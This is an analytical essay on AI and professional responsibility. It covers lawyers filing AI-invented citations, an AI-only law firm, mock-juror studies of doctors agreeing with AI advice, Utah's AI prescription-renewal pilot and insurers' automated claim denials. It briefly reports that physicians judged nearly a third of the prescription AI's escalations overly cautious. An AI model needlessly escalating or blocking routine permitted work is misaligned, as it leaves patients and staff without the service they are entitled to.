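Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps the standard list of such decisions. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) counted 129 cases around the end of May 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The latest figure, from the software vendor Vaquill (2026), is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The increase since June is about five entries a day.

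The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter lawyers from repeating the mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's list, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The count shows that sanctions and embarrassment have not stopped the practice.

But the count can't show that sanctions fail to deter. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If that number had grown twentyfold while the list grew seventeenfold, the rate of fake citations per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by 15 per cent. Judges and opponents also look for fakes now, so they probably catch a larger share. The list includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose, so the total is weak evidence of how licensed lawyers respond to the threat. It also leaves out fake cases that lawyers delete before anyone else sees them because they read about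 *Mata* and checked their drafts. A better test would compare the rate of fake citations per thousand filings among lawyers and self-represented litigants, before and after a well-known sanction.

### Cheap errors and expensive ones

False citations are unusually easy to catch, because anyone can look up a case on a free website and see whether it exists. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs 45 minutes to check the nine cases cited in a brief, which costs $225. If a fake would cost her $20,000 in fines and lost business, and the court or her opponent would notice it nine times in ten, checking saves money on average as long as more than one brief in 80 contains a fake. AI research tools may well produce fakes more often than that. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that even systems built for lawyers,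 which retrieve real documents before answering, gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer versions may do better.

An AI might also choose the weaker of two arguments or recommend a poor settlement. The judge in *Mata* noted that an incorrect statement of law does not by itself violate Rule 11. A losing argument violates it only if it had no chance of success. The client could sue for negligence, but carelessness and loss are both hard to prove for errors of judgment. If one such error in a hundred led to the same $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty for each error would be $200. That is less than the $225 cost of spending 45 minutes checking citations, and reviewing the whole strategy takes far longer. A lawyer who cares only about penalties will therefore check the citations but not review the strategy.

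Courts are partly concerned with the integrity of the record, which can differ from the client's interests. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers caught with invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. Lawyers must also sometimes use real citations to support bad advice, but nobody keeps a list of those instances. According to UNC Law Library, a southern US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could meet that requirement without having thought about the case.

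She may not even have to check the citations herself. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and tools like it will probably remove most invented cases before filing. Judges would then lose a useful sign that nobody read a brief carefully, and an unread brief would look just like one a lawyer had worked through line by line.

### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client uploads an invoice, and the system checks for problems such as an expired deadline, drafts the letters and, if necessary, prepares the claim through to trial. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, approval took eight months, and a letter threatening legal action costs £7.50.

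The SRA wanted assurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, keeping information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which prevents invented case citations, the error that courts catch most easily. It needs the client's approval for every step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

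The client's approval is a human sign-off, but it covers only part of the work. She knows whether she delivered the goods and whether the invoice is right, but probably not whether the letter gives the correct legal basis for her claim. Legal Era reports that Garfield's website disclaimed any advice on the merits of a case. A solicitor therefore has to review the law, and the firm's plans for that review have changed. At the launch, its founder, the litigator Philip Young, was checking every document himself and intended to move to checking a sample chosen by risk. Later in 2025, in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out. That solicitor was still Young, who said he would hire more if there were too many documents for him to check, and would also add automated checks.

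He was responding to *Mazur*, a High Court ruling that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in litigation but not conduct it, even under supervision. Young argued that the ruling did not affect Garfield, because software is not a person and so cannot "conduct litigation". If he is right, some human at the firm must be conducting it, which makes his own check more important. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. Miller and Nelson (2026), lawyers who acted for the winning side, explain in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* that unauthorised people may now do the work for an authorised person who has made proper arrangements for delegation and supervision. New SRA guidance in June confirmed that the supervisor keeps ultimate responsibility, as Hodge Jones & Allen's *A Year Of Litigation About 'Conduct of Litigation'* (2026) reports. The decision concerned human staff,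 but it suggests that in English law, responsibility for the work matters more than who does it.

Garfield won its first trial, a claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees, in May 2026. The software had prepared the claim, the answer to a counterclaim and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. In *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, Owens (2026) writes that the software prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement". That is hard to reconcile with Young's account of a solicitor checking each one, unless Owens means only the drafting or the firm has since switched to checking a sample.

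Checking everything was certainly feasible at that scale. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports more than 600 claims in just over a year, or about eleven a week. Checking will become harder as the number of claims grows, because £7.50 buys two minutes of a lawyer's time at £225 an hour. That was the rate for a trainee solicitor who competed against Garfield on a television programme. She took four hours to prepare a builder's claim for £4,500, at a price of £1,080 including tax. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information, but the builder said he would choose the AI.

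### Whom the licence protects

The traditional case for licensing is that clients cannot easily judge legal work, even after paying for it, so cheap and incompetent lawyers could drive out good ones. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) lists licensing among the institutions that counter this problem. Milton Friedman had already argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that professions tend to gain control of their own licences and use them to keep competitors out. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages among American workers. This fits Friedman's view, although licensing would also raise pay if it improved the work.

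Either motive would keep a lawyer's signature on AI output, but a profession protecting its income would care mainly that the signer was a member. Some of the evidence seems to fit the income motive. In *Mata*, the lawyer who signed was admitted to that court but had read none of the cases. Young complained that under the first *Mazur* ruling, someone who had run hundreds of cases might not be allowed to send a document that a newly qualified solicitor could.

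The SRA's decision on Garfield suggests that the regulator was not protecting lawyers' fees, since it approved a service that sends letters for £7.50. Its chief executive said that the profession could not "pull up the drawbridge" on such innovations. But lawyers have lost little income to Garfield so far, because it mostly takes on debts too small to be worth a solicitor's fee. Its winning client could not have afforded lawyers, according to Young, and her case created paid work for her barrister and the other side's legal team. Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory* expects more competition in low-value litigation to push fees down. If that happens, lawyers who ask for a solicitor to read every document should be able to show that the reading catches errors. Garfield could help to establish whether it does by publishing how often Young's checks led him to change something.

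## Doctors: malpractice risk and the pull towards agreeing with AI

A judge can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but can't look up the right dose of chemotherapy for a particular patient. So if the treatment harms her, a court has to decide whether her doctor took reasonable care. If an AI system advised him, the court must also decide how much it matters whether he followed the advice.

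### How malpractice law treats AI advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and German courts both judge malpractice claims against doctors under the general rules of negligence. In the United States, a lay jury usually hears experts hired by each side and decides whom to believe, whereas a German court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. In both countries, the test for negligence has moved from what doctors customarily do towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances.

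Most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for the final decision and treat the AI as a tool, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A doctor can be liable for acting carelessly on the AI's bad advice, and perhaps also for ignoring a tool that colleagues rely on. European doctors may choose their own methods as long as they meet the standard of their specialty, but *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that no such standard exists yet for using AI.

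Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, and two colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI takes on extra legal risk if it goes wrong. If so, liability would make doctors more willing to overrule AI in such cases.

### Four predictions and a chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that prediction against three others. If jurors "follow AI", they blame a doctor who rejects its advice, whatever the advice was. If they "follow standard care", they blame a doctor who departs from normal treatment, whatever the AI recommended. If they "follow both", a doctor is safest accepting standard advice, but risks blame for either accepting or rejecting unusual advice. Under "discretion", jurors defer to the doctor, and neither the AI's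 advice nor standard care matters much.

In March 2020, the researchers gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in all four versions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with a higher rating meaning less risk of liability. About 2,000 people took part, and 1,356 remained after exclusions for failed comprehension checks and other reasons.

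Tacconelli and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany. They asked laypeople to imagine themselves as jurors, and physicians as the medical expert. They told everyone that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so only its reasonableness was in dispute. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians at four university hospitals. The table gives the mean ratings from both studies.

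| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

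(The 2026 paper prints the physicians' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale. Its confidence intervals imply about 6.07.)

The doctors in the first and last rows gave the same standard dose, and their patients suffered the same harm. Yet all four groups rated the doctor lower when the AI had advised something else. Among Americans the difference was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. It was smaller among German adults, and among the physicians it could easily be due to chance. So Price's prediction looks wrong, at least for lay jurors, because standard care seems to protect a doctor less when an AI has recommended something else.

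Tacconelli and colleagues report that when the advice was non-standard, ratings of doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it were statistically equivalent in all three groups, meaning that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. The lay results support this well, since the plausible difference is at most about 0.4 of a point. The physicians' results support it less well, because they are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting, almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty physicians gave a doctor for rejecting standard advice.

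The researchers conclude that "follow both" best describes every group. This is a generous reading for the German physicians, because the interaction that would separate "follow both" from "follow AI" was not significant (P = 0.23). These physicians rated acceptance equally highly whether the advice was standard or not, as "follow AI" predicts. A larger sample might show that the experts who advise German courts favour agreement with AI more than American jurors do. The German physicians were also more lenient towards the doctor overall.

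Tobia and colleagues expected doctors' incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI use became more common. But among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two studies worded the question differently and excluded different people, so the drop may not reflect a real change in opinion. The second paper appeared in September 2026, but its data come from 2023 and 2024, before most people had used anything like today's systems.

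### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked mock jurors whether a radiologist had met his duty of care. In their first experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. The case had five versions. In one, he used no AI. In two others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or caught it, and the last two repeated these with the AI's error rate disclosed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to hold him liable if he had agreed with the AI than if he had disagreed, and that disclosing the error rates also reduced perceived liability.

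Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 19 of those along with 49 scans without one. Of its 68 flags, 49 are false, so a careful radiologist would have to overrule most of them. A juror who hears that the AI flagged the scan in question, but not how often its flags are false, may think the radiologist ignored a clear warning. The radiologist can't show the jury these figures if the hospital never obtained them from the developer.

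The team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, kept the AI's warning the same and varied how the radiologist worked. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms and has a CT scan. The AI correctly flags it as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, so the patient receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he reads it first without the AI and then with it, and reaches the same wrong conclusion both times.

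*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist read it twice. Penn State describes mock jurors as "almost 50%" more likely to side against the radiologist after one reading, but these counts give 41 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

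In this story the extra reading did nothing for the patient, so its only value was legal protection. If a lost claim costs $1 million and real juries behaved like these participants, it would save an average of $218,000 per lawsuit. An extra reading that takes $10 of the radiologist's time would pay for itself if at least one scan in 21,800 led to such a suit. Reading scans before seeing the AI's result may also catch more bleeds, but a study of mock jurors can't show that.

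### Staying in the decision and agreeing

Suppose the AI flags a scan and the radiologist thinks it is a false alarm. If she orders a follow-up scan anyway, the patient has an anxious day and somebody else pays the bill. If she overrules the AI and is right, the patient goes home and has no reason to sue. If she is wrong, the patient's lawyer will show the jury the AI's warning. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

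Liability can therefore keep a doctor involved in the decision while making her less useful. She improves on the AI only when she overrules it and is right, but lawsuits arise only when she is wrong. She may therefore go along with the AI even when she is fairly sure it has made a mistake, which distinguishes this from automation bias. She also has less reason to look hard at scans the AI has cleared, because she has some legal protection if she misses a bleed that it missed too.

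The pull towards agreeing with the AI weakens as a doctor becomes more confident that it is wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being held liable if harm occurs, and their experiment measured only the chance of being held liable. If overruling the AI doubles her chance of being blamed for a bad result, a doctor who thinks only of lawsuits should still overrule it whenever she expects that to cut the chance of harm by more than half. She will follow the AI in closer cases, where she thinks it is probably wrong but expects overruling it to cut the chance of harm by less than half. Patients benefit from this if the AI usually judges those cases better than she does.

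None of these experiments observed doctors at work, so they can't show how often this happens. The psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation, but one also thought a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would be to blame if a patient died by suicide.

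Unlike real jurors, participants in the mock trials heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. Most real claims also settle before a jury sees them. Every story ended in harm, so participants always judged the doctor with hindsight, and when he rejected the AI's advice, the outcome made the advice look right. Nobody rated a doctor whose refusal to follow an AI had saved the patient. Using only cases of harm is reasonable in a study of lawsuits, but it means the results provide little evidence about whether agreeing with AI is good medicine.

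### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

In Utah, the start-up Doctronic is testing whether routine prescription renewals need a doctor. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

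The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out how the AI may renew prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. It then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

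Physician review decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether Doctronic has obtained an extension.

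A doctor's name stays on the prescription throughout. Utah promises not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is as its "named prescriber" and who has no contact with the patient. Once the advance checks end, she could be the named prescriber on a renewal that no human approved, without risking her licence. A lawyer who signs an unread brief has no such protection. But the waiver covers only action by the licensing authority. The agreement preserves all of an injured patient's legal remedies, so the patient could still sue Doctronic and perhaps the named prescriber.

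It is harder to tell whether insurance would pay. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico, reports that malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, an arrangement similar to the insurance behind IDx-DR. But the agreement does not require any insurance, and neither the insurer nor the policy's terms appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the policy excludes. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello is concerned that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. An injured patient might have to defeat that disclaimer in court before collecting anything.

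The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The members argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and check that the drug still works, and that without this a patient could spend years on an outdated treatment. But according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the review they replace.

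The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already meeting the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason applies only to the first phase, since renewals go out unreviewed in the later ones.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The AI escalated the other 28 per cent of requests to a physician, and reviewers considered 31 per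 cent of these escalations overly cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, and they knew what the AI had recommended. High agreement could mean that the AI is good or that its reviewers defer to it. Asking physicians to decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer would help tell these apart. The state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident, that the disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

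If the physician's check takes two minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $5. Both physicians withheld approval from about 3 per cent of the recommended renewals. Taking that figure at face value, the check costs about $167 for each renewal it stops. By Learned Hand's test, Doctronic could drop the check if a wrongly renewed prescription caused less than $167 of harm on average. A wrongly renewed allergy tablet probably would. But one serious bleed from a blood thinner could cost as much as tens of thousands of checks, and a sample this small would be unlikely to include such a case.

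Doctronic has not yet shown that an insured AI can replace a doctor's signature. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so either few patients had used it or the state had continued the checks longer than planned. A physician had approved every renewal in the published results. The pilot does show that licensing, more than fear of lawsuits, kept the doctor in this decision. Doctronic was willing to face malpractice claims over renewals no doctor had approved, but it needed the state's permission to issue them.

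On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, including one in which an app made by Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that before each reduction in oversight, Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement with its reviewing physicians and identify every patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91 per cent would miss the agreement threshold, but its 97 per cent after a second opinion would meet it, so the result depends heavily on which disagreements are counted. The new agreements do not protect the companies or their clinicians from liability, and they leave the standard of care unchanged.

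The medical board had more say this time. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit, so it can't afford much of a doctor's time per patient. Each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although AI writes it.

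## Health insurers: doctors' signatures on automated denials

The physicians who check Doctronic's renewals could be sued if a patient comes to harm. Doctors who sign refusals for a health insurer are less likely to be sued, because they don't treat the patient. Refusing also usually saves their employer or its client money. Even so, American law relies on their signatures to protect patients from unfair refusals.

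An insurer can reject a claim without a doctor's review if the policy has lapsed or excludes the service. Rejecting a claim because the care was not medically necessary is a clinical judgment about a particular patient. Many states therefore require a company doctor to review the claim first, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise. Federal rules similarly require a physician or another suitable health professional to review such refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that now cover about half of people on Medicare.

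Software can do nearly all the work before a doctor signs a denial. A bill lists one code for the diagnosis and another for the test. A program checks both against the insurer's coverage rules, drafts the denial and puts it in a queue. The doctor can then sign it with or without opening the patient's file.

### Cigna's PxDx

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. The denial letter said the test was not "medically necessary" and carried the signature of a Cigna medical director. Internal records seen by ProPublica and its partner, The Capitol Forum, show that the director refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

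Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. The system turned down claims that did not match the list and sent them to medical directors, who signed the refusals in batches without opening a file. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

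Before PxDx, a refusal passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna simply paid many small bills. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed that expense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a proper review costing $200, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million. The cost of the old procedure had therefore protected patients with small claims, even if its doctors never caught an error.

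Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that making doctors review each one would add to the cost of medicine. He has a point if the list is accurate, since patients pay for unnecessary tests through their premiums. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex, so the people signing could not have known which patients were exceptions to the list.

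Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings with the right codes, and does not deny anyone care, since the review takes place after treatment. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all. Matching codes against a fixed list is simpler than what people now call AI, but the doctor's 1.2-second review would be no more useful if a more advanced program fed the same queue.

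In the California lawsuit, Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its policies promised and state law required. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the policy. He also thought that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he did not decide what Cigna's doctors actually did. He dismissed some of the claims, partly because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had never been used for three of the plaintiffs.

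In August 2026 both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.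 The program compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

A prediction like this could help a reviewer notice an unusually long stay, but the dispute is about whether staff were free to depart from it. The health news site STAT reported that managers told clinical employees to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a 20-day stay that is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to an average over many patients. WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care* reports that the complaint alleges employees who missed their targets risked discipline or dismissal. If so, these reviewers had a different problem from Cigna's doctors, because they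 might have had the time and records to see that a patient needed another week but not the authority to approve it.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only "a guide" and does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly every allegation. But ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that a US Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company could have tightened its policy at the same time, so this doesn't show that the program caused the increase.

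The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. They base this on the share of appealed refusals that the insurer or a later reviewer reversed, which is not the program's error rate. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include medical records the first reviewer didn't have.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers a related kind of refusal, the denial of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. In June 2024, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, nineteen insurers refused 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. The reversal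 rate was 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth had processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers therefore refused 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those refusals and won about 21 of the appeals. If the 98 unchallenged refusals were all correct, about 17 per cent of refusals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was 95 per cent. The inspector general concluded only that some patients had initially been refused necessary care. Reversals were much less common for other facilities, at 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive.

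The Minnesota court has dismissed most of the original claims, but in February 2025 it let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead. Those claims rest on UnitedHealth's own promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how nH Predict was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors. The members also want part of their premiums back. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they would have paid less if they had known software would replace the promised review.

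In September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence could defeat the claim for overpaid premiums. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court has since postponed one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether nH Predict overrode anyone's judgment.

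### What the new laws require of the reviewer

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The state's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires that person to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not base its conclusions solely on data about a group. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would not matter whether PxDx is an algorithm.

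Other states have chosen different wording:

| State law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not replace the health professional's role or deny care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical necessity |
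| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment |

Arizona's wording comes closest to banning what Cigna's doctors reportedly did, since nobody can individually review 50 claims in ten seconds. Nebraska's leaves more room for a token signature, because an insurer could argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial. A Texas court may have to decide whether a program that flags a claim has "partly" made the decision when a doctor then reads the claim and denies it.

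These laws require more than a licensed person's presence. They regulate what the reviewer considers, but do little to regulate how well she considers it. None of them sets a minimum time per case. California requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, but doesn't specify whether reading an AI-written summary is enough. If it is, insurers could again meet the requirement in seconds. California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically, but not to measure how often the doctor catches its mistakes. Maryland collects more useful evidence, because insurers there report their refusals and complaint outcomes to the regulator, and must now also report whether software was involved.

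Federal rules bar most private health plans from basing a reviewer's pay or promotion on how likely she is to support refusals. But an employer can reward speed without mentioning refusals, and when a queue contains only proposed refusals, the fastest doctor also refuses the most. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The state laws also leave out many patients, because they generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans such as Lokken's or plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. For situations like Lokken's, federal guidance from 2024 allows a Medicare Advantage plan to use software to predict the length of a stay, but not to end coverage based on that prediction alone.

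Where a state law requiring a licensed reviewer applies, an insurer can't legally undercut its rivals by leaving the doctor out, though it can still undercut them by giving the doctor less time. Cigna argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides California's requirement. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the requirement regulates insurance because it stops Californians from accepting a machine's decision "in exchange for a lower premium".

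### When nobody appeals

Whether an insurer gains from a wrongful refusal depends largely on whether the patient appeals. Suppose it refuses a bill of V dollars that it should have paid. Making the refusal costs c, a share a of patients appeal, a share r of the appeals succeed and each appeal costs h to handle. The insurer's average gain is:

V(1 − ar) − c − ah

Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Assume that every appeal succeeds and costs $300 to handle, and that the doctor earns $150 an hour, so her 1.2 seconds cost 5 cents. Wrongly refusing a $350 test then gains the insurer about $317. If a full review cost $300, the gain would fall to less than $18, and a doctor who had read the file might have paid the bill. With the 5-cent signature, wrongful refusals would lose money only if about 54 per cent of patients appealed. (When an employer funds the plan,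 it receives most of the saving, although the insurer can use the saving to win the employer's business.)

An insurer that loses an appeal also pays little beyond the bill it already owed. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that patients in employer plans could not use state law to sue insurers for injuries caused by a refusal to cover care. Under federal law they can generally recover the unpaid benefit, and sometimes their lawyers' fees, but no damages for the injury. Negligence law therefore gives these insurers much less reason than hospitals to review decisions carefully.

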